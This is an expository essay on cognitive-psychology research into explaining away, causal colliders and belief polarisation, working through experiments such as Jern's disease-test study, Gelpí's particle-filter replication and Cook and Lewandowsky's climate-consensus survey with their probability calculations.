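People might do better if they learned the probabilities from cases, as a doctor does. *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* (Rottman and Hastie, 2015) tested this with 51 students, who saw the measurements of 32 imaginary people, one at a time. Diagrams showed that two bodily variables, such as the absorption of water and of protein, could each raise a third. Each cause was high in half the cases. A high cause had a 50% chance of raising the effect, which was never high without at least one high cause. The students then estimated the causes in new people and earned eight cents for each correct answer.

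| What the students knew | Correct probability of H | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is high | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| The effect and the second cause are high | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The effect is high and the second cause is low | 1 | 0.69 |

Learning that the second cause was present should have lowered the students' estimates of the first cause's probability by 0.11, but it raised them by 0.11. They gave almost the same answer whether the second cause was present or absent, though the answers should have differed by 0.40. In another version with more extreme probabilities, people explained away better, though still not enough.

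Rottman and Hastie also tried variables that could take any value from 0 to 100. These might be easier to reason about, because many people can see that if a child's score is the average of the parents' scores, a higher score for one parent means a lower score for the other. For a given level of the effect, each extra point on one cause should have lowered the estimate of the other by 0.80 points. The 50 students lowered their estimates by between 0.14 and 0.42 points on average, allowing for the margin of error, or about a fifth to a half of the correct amount. Only five students discounted more than they should have.

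### Why people discount too little

One explanation is that people treat independent causes as linked, so that one makes the other more likely. Tešić tests this using an experiment Rottman and Hastie published in 2016. Each cause had a probability of 0.25 regardless of the other, but participants estimated it at 0.45 when the other was present and 0.35 when it was absent. Someone who believed those estimates should have given a cause a probability of 0.54 after seeing the effect and 0.55 after also learning that the second cause was present. The participants' averages were 0.58 and 0.56, so they reasoned roughly correctly from their mistaken beliefs about the causes.

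A perceived link between the causes cannot be the whole explanation. In Rottman and Hastie's 2015 experiment, students judged one cause about equally likely whether the other was present (an average probability of 0.52) or absent (0.51). They saw no link, but they still failed to explain away. Most of Tešić and colleagues' participants also accepted that the causes were independent.

People might instead believe that the causes strengthen each other's effects. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, asked 50 people about an island where three types of mosquito carry an invented disease called Ling fever. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two types, that a person has a 0.2 probability of an infected bite from each, and that either bite alone causes fever with probability 0.2. If the bites act independently, learning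 that someone with fever had one infected bite should lower the probability that they had the other from 0.59 to 0.31. If both bites together cause fever with probability 0.9, the probability should fall only from 0.68 to 0.53.

Cruz and colleagues' results suggest that assumptions of this kind are part of the explanation. They also suggest that people may not bother to revise a probability when the correct change is too small to seem meaningful. This fits Tešić and colleagues' results, in which more people gave the right direction when the correct drop was larger.

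*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) uses a model called the mutation sampler, in which people estimate probabilities by imagining possible states of the system. They start with everything present or everything absent, then change one variable at a time, spending more time on more likely states. This produces correct answers given enough time, but people who stop early give too much weight to the state they started from.

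The coin problem shows how this would weaken explaining away. Both coins should land heads 4% of the time, only the first 16% and only the second 16%. Suppose a person imagines "both heads" too often and in effect gives it a weight of 14 instead of 4, leaving the other two at 16. After the light comes on, they give the first coin a 30/46, or 0.65, probability of heads. After learning that the second coin landed heads, they lower this to 14/30, or 0.47. The drop is 0.19 instead of the correct 0.36. The same error makes the coins seem linked, so the model can explain why weak explaining away and treating independent variables as linked often occur together. Rehder uses the model to predict when people should stop treating independent variables as linked.

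Tešić and colleagues propose two other explanations. Some people seem to divide a fixed amount of belief between the causes. They reason correctly that at least one cause must have occurred, but forget that both might have. With two equally likely causes, they give each a probability of 0.5. With priors of 0.2 and 0.1, as in a second experiment, this gives 0.67 and 0.33. The correct answers are 0.71 and 0.36, so dividing belief works quite well when causes are rare.

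A person might also answer 0.5 to mean "I don't know". Tešić and colleagues tested this in a third experiment with three causes, where dividing belief equally gives each a probability of 1/3. They concluded that uncertainty about how to answer did not explain the earlier results, although dividing belief accounted for only about 18% of the errors in this experiment.

Other people seem to think of a probability as a property of the coin. They reason that a coin with a 20% tendency to land heads still has that tendency after the light comes on, so their answer stays at 0.20. The question was about what had happened on one toss, but its wording makes the confusion understandable. Tešić and colleagues expected this confusion to be most common with coins and least common with the dinner party. The share of people who kept to the priors was 61% for the coins, 50% for the balls and 45% for the party.

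In the first experiment, dividing belief and keeping to the prior together accounted for 78% of the errors in estimating the causes from the effect. But 101 people gave answers that fitted both explanations, because with priors of 0.5 both give 0.5. Another 90 people gave answers that fitted only dividing belief, and 99 gave answers that fitted only keeping to the prior. It is also hard to believe that so many people think of probability as a physical tendency. Some may just have repeated a number the researchers gave them, which would be easier with coins than with guests.

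### What weak explaining away does to polarisation

Alice and Bob never find out whether the Directory that lists Carol is reputable, so they don't face the second question in these experiments. But their beliefs about the Directory matter only if finding out would have changed their opinion of Carol. After seeing D, a person's belief in H should be a weighted average:

P(H | D) = P(V | D) × P(H | D, V) + P(not-V | D) × P(H | D, not-V)

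If someone would give H nearly the same probability whether V was true or false, then how likely they think V is makes little difference to their belief in H. People who barely respond to the second cause should therefore interpret the evidence similarly, even if they disagree about that cause.

A simple way to model this is to move the two numbers in each column of the Directory's table closer to their average. If people respond half as much as they should, a qualified candidate has a 0.7 probability of an entry if the Directory is reputable and 0.3 if it isn't, instead of 0.9 and 0.1. For an unqualified candidate, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.1 and 0.5.

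| Response to the Directory's reputation | Alice, starting at 0.60 | Bob, starting at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Half | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| A quarter | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| None | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Bob's belief falls only if his response is at least 42% of the correct one. Below that, both managers think better of Carol. In Rottman and Hastie's experiment with continuous variables, people's response was about a fifth to a half of the correct amount, and in their experiment with present-or-absent causes, it was close to zero. If people treated the Directory the same way, Bob's opinion of Carol would fall slightly or rise. Guess and Coppock found a similar pattern with the death penalty, where supporters and opponents mostly moved in the direction of the evidence, though there are many other possible reasons for that.

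However, people may respond much better to a sign reversal. The experiments on stated and learned probabilities above used causes that make the effect more likely, which *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* describes as the standard setting. To explain away in that setting, people have to become less confident in one cause because of another, unrelated cause. Bob only has to know that an entry in a disreputable directory is a bad sign. The correct change is also larger, since learning that the Directory is disreputable should lower Alice's belief in Carol by 0.67, compared with a drop of 0.36 for the first coin. An experiment using the Directory's table would answer the question better than extrapolating from the coin and mosquito problems.

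The effect on polarisation also depends on why people explain away too little. If they update too cautiously in general, two people who should move in opposite directions still will, but not as far. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists this caution as a separate error. People who keep to their priors won't move at all.

People who assume that qualified candidates and reputable directories go together will tend to believe in both or neither. A collider can separate Carol's supporters from her critics only when beliefs are paired in this way. This assumed link would weaken each manager's response to the entry, but it could help to explain why the two groups move apart.

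The same assumption would have the opposite effect in Jern and colleagues' collider model of the death penalty experiment. In that model, people polarise only if they expect the experts to disagree with them, but people who think experts are more likely to believe in a deterrent effect if it is real will expect the experts to agree with them.

None of this undermines the explanations based on rival causes, such as the surveyors' two possible leaks or the four possible strengths of the deterrent effect. In those cases it is correct to divide belief among the possibilities, so people who find that natural should have little trouble.

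Dividing belief can even make two people update in opposite directions when correct reasoning would move them in the same direction. Suppose both give the first coin a probability of 0.5, but one gives the second coin 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. When the light comes on, their probabilities for the first coin should both rise, to 0.91 and 0.53. If they instead divide their belief in proportion to the priors, the first person's probability rises to 0.83 and the second's falls to 0.36.

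Tešić and colleagues' results suggest that few people would go that far. The priors were 0.7, so participants who divided belief equally between the causes would have lowered the probability of each to 0.5 after seeing the effect. Only 14% of those who had repeated the priors correctly did so. The median participant stayed at 0.7. In the two-coin example, the second person would therefore be more likely to stay at 0.5 than to fall to 0.36.

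## Experiments that give people their priors

Jern and colleagues' models of the death penalty experiment depend on beliefs that nobody measured, so the modellers could choose assumptions that gave the right result. An experimenter can prevent this by telling participants how probable each possibility is before they see any evidence. The modeller then has to make a prediction in advance, and can't explain a failure by appealing to some belief the participants might have held. Randomly assigning the priors also helps, because people who start with different priors then don't differ systematically in their politics or in what they have read.

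### Four diseases and two tests

Jern and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with invented diseases. A patient has one of four diseases. L1 and L2 belong to a class called "allozedic", and Y1 and Y2 to a class called "hypozedic". The doctor needs to know the class because the treatment depends only on that. A test for the individual diseases is fairly accurate but sometimes wrong. In the paper's illustration, it identifies the right disease 70% of the time and gives each of the three wrong answers 10% of the time.

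Two doctors agree about all of this but disagree about how common each disease is. The last three columns give their probabilities that the disease is hypozedic.

| | L1 | L2 | Y1 | Y2 | Before testing | After results L1 and Y1 | After results L2 and Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Dr B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

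Suppose one test comes back L1 and another Y1, so at least one is wrong. The probability of this pair of results is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if the patient has L1 or Y1, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 otherwise, so L1 and Y1 both become more probable relative to the other two diseases. Dr A thinks Y1 is eight times as common as L1, attributes the L1 result to error, and becomes more confident that the disease is hypozedic. Dr B reasons in the same way and becomes more confident that it is allozedic. If the results had been L2 and Y2, the doctors would have ended up agreeing completely.

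The direction of these changes doesn't depend on the accuracy of the test. After results L1 and Y1, a doctor's belief in the hypozedic class should rise if

P(Y1) / P(L1) > P(Y2) / P(L2)

and fall if the inequality is reversed. This holds for any test that is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, provided the wrong answers are equally likely. Jern and colleagues also show that their predictions survive if people distort the stated frequencies in the way that prospect theory, a standard account of decisions under risk, describes. A modeller therefore has almost nothing left to adjust.

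The disease determines both the class and the test results, so the graph has a common-cause structure, like the model with four possible strengths of deterrence. The caption to the paper's diagram refers to the triangle, but the probability tables are for a common cause. The task tests whether people polarise when correct reasoning requires it. It does not test the collider, and people's weak explaining away of independent causes need not affect the results.

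### What the participants did

Jern and colleagues recruited 417 people through Mechanical Turk. Each saw a chart of the diseases that 1,000 earlier patients with the same symptoms had turned out to have. Most of those patients had a disease from one class, either allozedic or hypozedic, which the researchers chose at random. The proportions were more lopsided than Dr A's, to make any effect easier to detect. Participants rated their confidence on a scale from −100 (certain that the disease belonged to one class) to +100 (certain that it belonged to the other). They then saw two conflicting test results and rated their confidence again.

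The results named different diseases in different conditions:

- **Confidence should rise.** The tests named the commoner disease of the favoured class and the rarer disease of the other class.
- **Confidence should fall.** The tests named the rarer disease of the favoured class and the commoner disease of the other class.
- **Confidence should stay the same.** This was the control condition, in which one test indicated an allozedic disease and the other a hypozedic one, without naming a disease.

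Before giving their second rating, some participants also read that the tests couldn't both be accurate and had to choose which one was more likely to be right.

A person in any condition might become less certain because each class now has a test in its favour, stay equally certain because the tests seem to cancel out, or become more certain after dismissing the less likely result. Jern and colleagues expected to find all three responses in every condition, so they compared their proportions across conditions.

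| Share of participants | With the forced choice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| More certain, when confidence should rise | 43% | about 35% |
| More certain, in the control condition | 22% | 20% |
| Less certain, when confidence should fall | 63% | 52% |
| Less certain, in the control condition | 39% | 38% |

The 35% figure is inferred from the published test statistic. All four differences from the control condition are in the predicted direction and statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in that direction. The weakest, 52% against 38%, would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-tailed test.

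These differences are hard to explain by a fixed habit. One test always supported people's first opinion, so those who always look for such support could have found it in every condition. People who always treat conflicting evidence as a reason for doubt would have become less certain in every condition.

But many participants gave the wrong answer. When confidence should have risen, 57% of those who answered the forced-choice question did not become more certain. Among those who didn't have to answer it, 40% became less certain, which was the most common response. The question appeared to help, though its effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

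A pair polarises only if both people become more certain. With the forced choice, if one person sees the chart and another sees its mirror image, the chance of this is about 0.43 × 0.43, or 18%. With the control results, it is about 5%. The planted priors more than tripled the frequency of polarising pairs, but more than four-fifths of the pairs that should have polarised did not.

### A replication that measured the size of the change

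A person whose rating rises from 30 to 33 counts as more certain in these percentages, just like one whose rating rises from 30 to 90. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 314 American adults and also measured how much each person's belief changed. They preregistered the study, recording their plans publicly before collecting the data. They told everyone that the test was right 70% of the time and required them to choose which result was more likely to be accurate.

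The proportions were similar to the original ones. When confidence should have risen, 44.8% of participants became more certain, compared with 30.5% in the control condition. When it should have fallen, 52.7% became less certain, compared with 27.6%.

The average changes were much less even. The table shows how much each group's change in confidence differed from the control group's, in points on the scale from −100 to 100. Cohen's d is that difference divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

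| | Difference from control | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence should fall | −32.2 | −0.86 |
| Confidence should rise | +2.3 | 0.05 |

Participants started out too confident, giving the favoured class a probability of 0.72 when the chart implied 0.65. From there, an ideal reasoner would have moved almost 30 points in either direction. Participants' confidence fell by about the right amount when it should have fallen, but when it should have risen, their average was nearly the same as the control group's. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference was at most about 14 points.

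The two measures can disagree because large decreases can cancel out small increases. The published statistics imply that about 26% of the people whose confidence should have risen became less certain, nearly the same share as in the control condition. More of the others became more certain than in the control condition, so the increases must have been small, or the decreases larger than in the control condition. A decrease can be large because someone who decides that the unlikely test is right may move to the other end of the scale.

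The control condition may also be a poor baseline, because its tests didn't name particular diseases. The other two conditions differed only in which diseases the tests named, and their average changes were 34.5 points apart, compared with nearly 60 for ideal reasoners. People may have responded to the priors about 60% as much as they should have, and also lost about 15 points of confidence from seeing two specific diagnoses contradict each other. In the condition where confidence should have risen, these two effects would almost cancel.

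### Two hypotheses at a time

Gelpí and colleagues explain the shortfall by supposing that people can consider only a few hypotheses at once. Their model is a particle filter, a method statisticians use to approximate Bayesian updating when the full calculation is too long. The reasoner draws a few hypotheses at random, with the more probable ones more likely to be drawn. Each new piece of evidence increases the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. If nearly all the weight ends up on a few hypotheses, the reasoner draws a new set from those that remain, and can also consider replacing a hypothesis with a better one.

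They compared reasoners who hold 2, 10 or 100 hypotheses. Those with 10 or 100 come close to ideal reasoning, while those with only two tend to change their beliefs too little. A simplified version without replacements, using Dr A's priors and the results L1 and Y1, shows why.

| The two hypotheses Dr A draws | Chance | Belief in hypozedic after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both hypozedic | 0.42 | 1 |
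| Both allozedic | 0.12 | 0 |
| Y1 and L2 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Y2 and L2 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Y1 and L1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Y2 and L1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

More than half the time, both hypotheses belong to the same class, so no test result can change the reasoner's opinion of the class. The average belief therefore rises from 0.65 to only 0.73, when it should reach 0.82. For the results L2 and Y2, it falls to 0.57, when it should fall to 0.50. Both changes are about half as large as they should be.

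The reasoner has to choose the hypotheses before the results arrive, because someone who waited and then compared only the two diseases named in the results would polarise too much. They would compare Dr A's 0.40 for Y1 with 0.05 for L1 and conclude that the disease was hypozedic with a probability of 0.89. This shortcut gives the right direction for both pairs of results, so a participant could pass the original test by comparing two bars on the chart.

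A model with two hypotheses fitted the answers best. The answers were about nine times as probable under this model as under the ideal model, and four or five times as probable as under the models with ten hypotheses. Allowing the reasoner ten attempts, rather than one, to replace a hypothesis made little difference.

This is moderate evidence that people consider too few possibilities, but it comes from comparing a small family of models. The best model doesn't explain the most striking feature of the data, which is that participants lowered their confidence almost as much as they should have but barely raised it. Holding two hypotheses reduces both increases and decreases in confidence. Gelpí and colleagues note the same imbalance in the original experiment, and suggest that ambiguous evidence may make it easier for people to lose confidence than to gain it.

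More generally, they argue that limited reasoning can reduce polarisation. Psychologists often cite mental shortcuts as a reason people with opposing views move apart. In this task, though, moving apart takes more reasoning than keeping the same view, because a person has to notice that one of the test results is probably false and work out which.

### Adding a personal cost

Participants had no stake in whether an imaginary disease was hypozedic, so Gelpí and colleagues ran a second preregistered study, with 1,206 American adults, that gave some of them a reason to prefer one answer. The task had the same structure, but the problem was now in the participant's home state: an acidic lake, acidic soil, a crop pest or a spreading disease. Each problem had four possible causes in two classes. The lake's acidity, for example, might come from either of two chemicals released by human activity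 or either of two released by natural geology. Half the participants read that if the cause belonged to one of the classes, dealing with it would raise their own taxes by 5%.

Across all participants, the results were similar to those of the first study but weaker. The proportions again shifted in the predicted directions. On average, confidence fell by 11.1 points more than in the control condition when it was predicted to fall, and rose by 0.6 points more when it was predicted to rise (d = 0.02). Because this study had four times as many people as the first, the margin of error around the 0.6-point rise was under 5 points, so a large average increase is very unlikely.

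The threat of higher taxes had no detectable effect on how people revised their beliefs. The threatened participants had noticed it, since they rated the possible responses as 17.5 points more likely to affect them personally than the other participants did. Those who found the issue especially relevant moved slightly towards the cause that would cost them money, which is the opposite of what motivated reasoning predicts. That result came from an unplanned analysis and was only just statistically significant.

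Gelpí and colleagues modelled motivated reasoning by making the particle filter favour hypotheses from the class the person would like to be true when it searches for replacements. Thinking for longer then gives the person more chances to find a convenient explanation. This change did not improve the fit, because it predicted a bias that was absent from people's answers. The data were more than 200 times as probable under the best model without motivated reasoning as under any model with it.

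The finding covers one kind of motive and one way of modelling it. The tax was imaginary, and even a real tax would put a different kind of pressure on people than loyalty to a party or a religion does. A person who wants to protect a belief might also dispute the accuracy of an unwelcome test, which the model does not allow for.

Some of the participants' existing opinions did affect their answers, but at an earlier stage. Before they saw any test results, liberals and moderates were more inclined to blame human activity for acid lakes and soil, whichever cause the chart favoured. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that motives and politics may determine which background information people consider relevant without much changing how they handle new evidence. The researchers had therefore only partly succeeded in giving participants their priors, because people combine the numbers on the chart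 with what they already think when a story resembles a real dispute.

### Disagreements about who is independent

Experimenters can use the same method to give people beliefs about sources. Agreement among three commentators who all read the same newspaper should count for less if the newspaper is why they agree than if they reached the same conclusion separately. Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, argue that two people who hear the same conflicting testimony can therefore move apart in their beliefs if they disagree about which side's sources are more independent.

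Their graph extends the Bovens and Hartmann model, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one guesses. Three sources each give a report, and each report has two causes, the truth and that source's reliability. Each source's reliability depends on its own factor if the sources are independent, while a single shared factor determines whether all three are reliable if they are dependent.

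Suppose that each factor has a 50% chance of making a source reliable, and that a guess is equally likely to go either way. An independent source then supports a true claim with probability 0.75 and a false one with probability 0.25, so three of them in agreement have a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. For three dependent sources, the probability of agreement on the claim is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5625 if it is true and 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 if it is false, which gives a ratio of 9. (It would be only 3 if two of them simply copied the other, but in this model unreliable sources guess separately even when they are dependent.)

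Now suppose three commentators call a politician guilty and three call the politician innocent. A listener who thinks only the accusers are independent gets a combined ratio of 27/9 = 3 in favour of guilt, and raises the probability of guilt from 0.50 to 0.75. A listener who thinks only the defenders are independent lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25. As with Henderson and Gebharter's two conflicting reports, the testimony as a whole has a sign reversal, although no single source is misleading.

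The model also suggests why people might disagree along political lines about whether sources are independent. Dependent sources are more likely to be wrong together, so a group that agrees on something implausible looks more dependent. With the same numbers, and an initial 50% chance that the group is dependent, a listener who gives the claim a probability of 0.1 should raise that chance to 67%, while one who gives it 0.9 should raise it only to 57%. After many such disagreements, each camp would see its opponents as the ones repeating a shared line. The thesis *A Bayesian Network Model of Political Belief Polarisation* describes a similar feedback loop, in which people attribute bias to sources they disagree with and then give less weight to those sources' later reports.

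To test whether people respond to independence at all, Young and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 351 British participants. Each read four short reports about politicians in a made-up democracy, who were accused of evading tax, claiming false expenses, bullying staff or lying to avoid a speeding fine. In every report, three commentators thought the politician was guilty and three disagreed. The commentators on one side had very similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, while those on the other side had very different ones. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 at the start and again after hearing from each side. Across the four reports, the researchers varied which side spoke first and which was less independent.

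| | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Towards the claim of a more independent group | 9.34 |
| Towards the claim of a more dependent group | 3.92 |
| Belief in guilt, when the accusers were more independent | +2.85 |
| Belief in guilt, when the defenders were more independent | −8.00 |

All of these differences are statistically reliable, and the last two rows show opposite movement. However, the rows are arithmetically related. Belief in guilt ended 10.85 points higher when the accusers were the more independent group, and apart from rounding this must be twice the difference between 9.34 and 3.92. The last two rows average about −2.6, so across both cases people also tended to move towards innocence.

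The experiment establishes that people use information about independence in roughly the right way, but it is a less direct test of polarisation. The same participants' beliefs moved up after some reports and down after others because the researchers had described the commentators differently, not because participants brought opposing views about the commentators to a single report. The descriptions of the two groups can stand in for planted priors, but participants received them with the testimony, immediately after each group's verdict.

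Young and colleagues acknowledge that they made the task easy by telling people how similar the sources were. In politics, people would have to notice this for themselves, and earlier experiments give mixed results on whether they do. Some found that people give less weight to experts who trained at the same school or to investigators who have read each other's reports, while others found little or no effect. Young and colleagues also checked only whether the changes went in the direction the model predicted, not whether they were the predicted size.

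They suggest that disagreement about sources could explain why the death penalty result replicates poorly. If mixed evidence polarises people only when they differ about which sources to trust, it should not polarise groups that agree about the sources, and none of the replications measured whether participants agreed about them. Young lists a 2025 journal version, *Belief Polarization Can Be Caused by Disagreements Over Source Independence*, whose subtitle mentions an application to real-world politics.

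### The search for a direct test of the collider

A full test of the collider would first give people opposing beliefs about a second cause that is independent of the claim, then show them all the same single piece of evidence. No published experiment seems to have done this, but two lines of research have tested parts of it.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, varied the reliability of the source of a message. People became more confident of a claim when a reliable source made it and less confident when an unreliable source did. The collider model of polarisation requires this reversal. The results count against the Bovens and Hartmann model, in which no source can lower belief in what it reports, and fit better with a model by the philosophers Olsson and Angere, in which a source can be systematically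 wrong. In related experiments, people rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected to be true, as they should if they are updating their beliefs about both the claim and the source.

So people can treat a statement as evidence that it is false, which was the doubtful step in the earlier argument that weak explaining away might prevent polarisation. But reasoning about a source known to be unreliable is easier than reasoning about one that might be, like Alice and Bob's Directory.

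Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, tested a collider with measured beliefs. In their graph, a source's statement depends on whether the claim is true, the source's expertise, and the strength and direction of its bias. An impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert guesses, and a biased source supports its own side regardless of the facts.

In the first study, participants read conversations in which James tells Anne what someone has said about a new government policy. The source is either the head of a policy institute or a construction worker, and supports the government, the opposition or neither. Anne has no prior opinion, and participants estimate what she should now believe. Participants had already rated each source's bias and expertise, so the researchers could calculate a prediction for every answer without fitting anything to the answers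 themselves.

The model predicts that a source is more persuasive when it speaks against its own side. Suppose a government supporter has an 80% chance of being biased, an 80% chance of being an expert, and a 90% chance of leaning towards the government if biased. Praise for the policy then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and raises Anne's belief from 0.50 to 0.55. The same praise from an equally biased opposition supporter has a ratio of 2.6 and raises her belief to 0.72.

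Participants' answers showed this effect. Among the 145 people who passed attention and memory checks, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.61, and in a preregistered follow-up it was 0.51. People therefore consider several causes of a statement at once, though with a good deal of noise. They were less predictable when they had to revise their opinion of the source, with correlations of 0.38 for its expertise and 0.16 for the strength of its bias.

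In this model, a single statement cannot move observers' beliefs in opposite directions, because even the least reliable source makes statements that are unrelated to the truth, never systematically opposed to it. The conversations were also set in a fictional country to keep participants' own loyalties from interfering, and Anne always started with an open mind.

An experiment with Carol's résumé could combine the missing pieces. Researchers could tell half the participants that nine in ten such directories are reputable and the other half that one in ten are, and give everyone the same table of probabilities for an entry. Average opinions of Carol should rise in one half and fall in the other. If people largely ignore the Directory's reputation, they should rise in both.

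## Surveys on climate change and election fraud

An experimenter can tell people how common an invented disease is, but can't decide what they think of climate scientists or election officials. To study real disputes, researchers can ask people about their relevant beliefs, fit a causal graph to the answers, and check whether it explains how people react to new evidence. They have done this for disputes over the cause of global warming and alleged fraud in the 2020 American presidential election.

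### A message about the scientific consensus

In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians online. About half, chosen at random, read a short text with a graphic explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Everyone answered questions about free markets, their trust in climate scientists, how many climate scientists agree, and whether they accepted human-caused warming.

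People who had not read the message estimated on average that 57% of climate scientists agreed, and people who had read it estimated 91%. In Australia the message also increased acceptance of human-caused warming, most of all among supporters of free markets. In the United States it increased acceptance among most people but reduced it among the strongest free-market supporters, who also became more distrustful of climate scientists. These supporters had raised their estimates of the consensus about as much as other Americans, so they had not ignored the message.

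The statistical evidence for this reversal is weak. Tests of whether free-market views changed the message's effect differently in the two countries fell just on either side of the 0.05 significance threshold, with p = 0.06 for acceptance of warming and p = 0.04 for the share of climate change that people attributed to humans.

Cook and Lewandowsky's graph has arrows from free-market support to two other variables, human-caused warming and trust in climate scientists, and arrows from both of those to a scientific consensus. As with the residents who disagreed about their city's institutions, a single disagreement affects both what people believe beforehand and how they interpret the evidence. Cook and Lewandowsky chose the probabilities that best matched the survey answers, separately for each country. The American estimates for people at the two ends of the free-market scale are:

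| | Strongest opponent of free markets | Strongest supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of human-caused warming | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Probability that climate scientists are trustworthy | 0.98 | 0.28 |

The probability of a consensus depends on the other two variables:

| Probability of a consensus | Warming is human-caused | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists are trustworthy | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Scientists are not trustworthy | 0.04 | 0.84 |

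The lower row reverses the upper one. For the strongest supporter of free markets, a consensus has a probability of 0.28 × 0.77 + 0.72 × 0.04 = 0.24 if warming is human-caused and 0.28 × 0.01 + 0.72 × 0.84 = 0.61 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.4, so learning of the consensus lowers this person's belief in human-caused warming from 0.18 to 0.08. It also lowers their trust in climate scientists from 0.28 to 0.07. Learning of the same consensus makes the strongest opponent of free markets almost certain that warming is human-caused.

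In the Australian estimates, someone who distrusts the scientists expects a consensus with probability 0.94 if warming is human-caused and 0.48 if it isn't. The consensus is therefore weak evidence for human-caused warming even to someone who distrusts scientists completely, so nobody's belief in it falls. Cook and Lewandowsky say they can't explain why the two countries differ.

They interpret the American figure of 0.84 as an expectation that scientists will collude, or fall into groupthink, and agree on human-caused warming even though it is false. This expectation is not enough to produce the reversal, because scientists who would announce a consensus whatever the facts would do so about as often if warming were real. If the 0.04 in the table were also 0.84, the strongest free-market supporter's belief would rise from 0.18 to 0.22. It would fall only if this person thought untrustworthy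 scientists were clearly less likely to agree on human-caused warming if it is true (a probability below about 0.55) than if it is false (0.84). Such scientists would be misleading and not just unreliable, and talk of a hoax doesn't explain why anyone would think that of them.

### What the fitted graph can support

The estimates come from survey answers, so they are harder to adjust at will than the assumptions in the death penalty models, but they still depend on some strong simplifications.

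In the survey, the priors came from people who did not read the message and the posteriors came from different people who did. Because people were randomly assigned to the two groups, comparing them is a fair way to estimate average effects, but it can't show that any particular person's belief fell.

The model also treats scores on a scale as probabilities. An estimate that 57% of climate scientists agree becomes a 57% probability that there is a consensus. These are different beliefs, because someone could be certain that 57% of scientists agree and therefore certain that there is no consensus.

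The largest changes are extrapolations to the ends of the free-market scale, where there were few participants. With the American estimates, belief in human-caused warming falls for people above about 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale, but at 0.8 it falls only from 0.34 to 0.31. The extremes can be misleading. With the Australian estimates, the message would cut the strongest free-market supporter's trust in climate scientists from 0.48 to 0.08, although trust hardly changed among the Australians in the survey. Cook and Lewandowsky point out that this part of the curve lies well beyond their data, and say they are more interested in the general pattern than in how accurately the model fits.

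### Later tests of the consensus message

The largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024), found no sign of a backlash among 10,527 people recruited mainly through social media and mailing lists. Participants first estimated how many climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. One group then read that 97% do, a second read that 97% do and 88% consider climate change a crisis, and a third read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. After a short distraction about a science fiction film, participants gave a new estimate and answered questions about their own beliefs.

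| Effect of the 97% message | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Estimate of the scientific consensus | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The message therefore substantially changed what people thought scientists believed, but had little effect on people's own beliefs. Adding the statement about a crisis made no further difference to those beliefs.

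Right-leaning people and people with little trust in climate scientists raised their estimates of the consensus more than others did. They started with lower estimates, which left more room for an increase. Among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left tended to move further. Rational people would respond this way if they differed in how much they trusted the source but none thought it misleading.

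These comparisons don't quite test Cook and Lewandowsky's result. Većkalov and colleagues checked whether trust and ideology changed the message's effect on people's estimates of the *consensus*. In Cook and Lewandowsky's survey, strong American free-market supporters had also raised those estimates, and the reversal was in their belief about *warming*. The newer samples also contained fewer people like them. Two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, and before reading anything they estimated the consensus at 85% on average, compared with 57% for people in the earlier survey who had not read its message.

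A newer American study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), directly measured how ten messages affected the attitudes of 13,544 people. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between parties. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, the most successful message emphasised the scientific consensus and warned readers about fake debates intended to undermine it. If hearing about a consensus commonly made American conservatives less concerned about the climate, that message should have divided the parties.

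Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that, in an earlier international study, a message about the consensus increased support for climate policy by 9% in Romania but reduced it by 5% in Canada. Country averages can't show whether people with different priors moved apart, and a few countries should differ by chance when many are compared. Većkalov and colleagues, whose study included Canada, found evidence that the message's effect on support for public action did not differ between countries.

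Cook and colleagues' follow-up experiment raises a different problem for the graph. According to *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation* (2025), the experiment showed that misinformation about the consensus also polarised people. Those with little support for free markets became more accepting of climate change, and strong supporters became less accepting.

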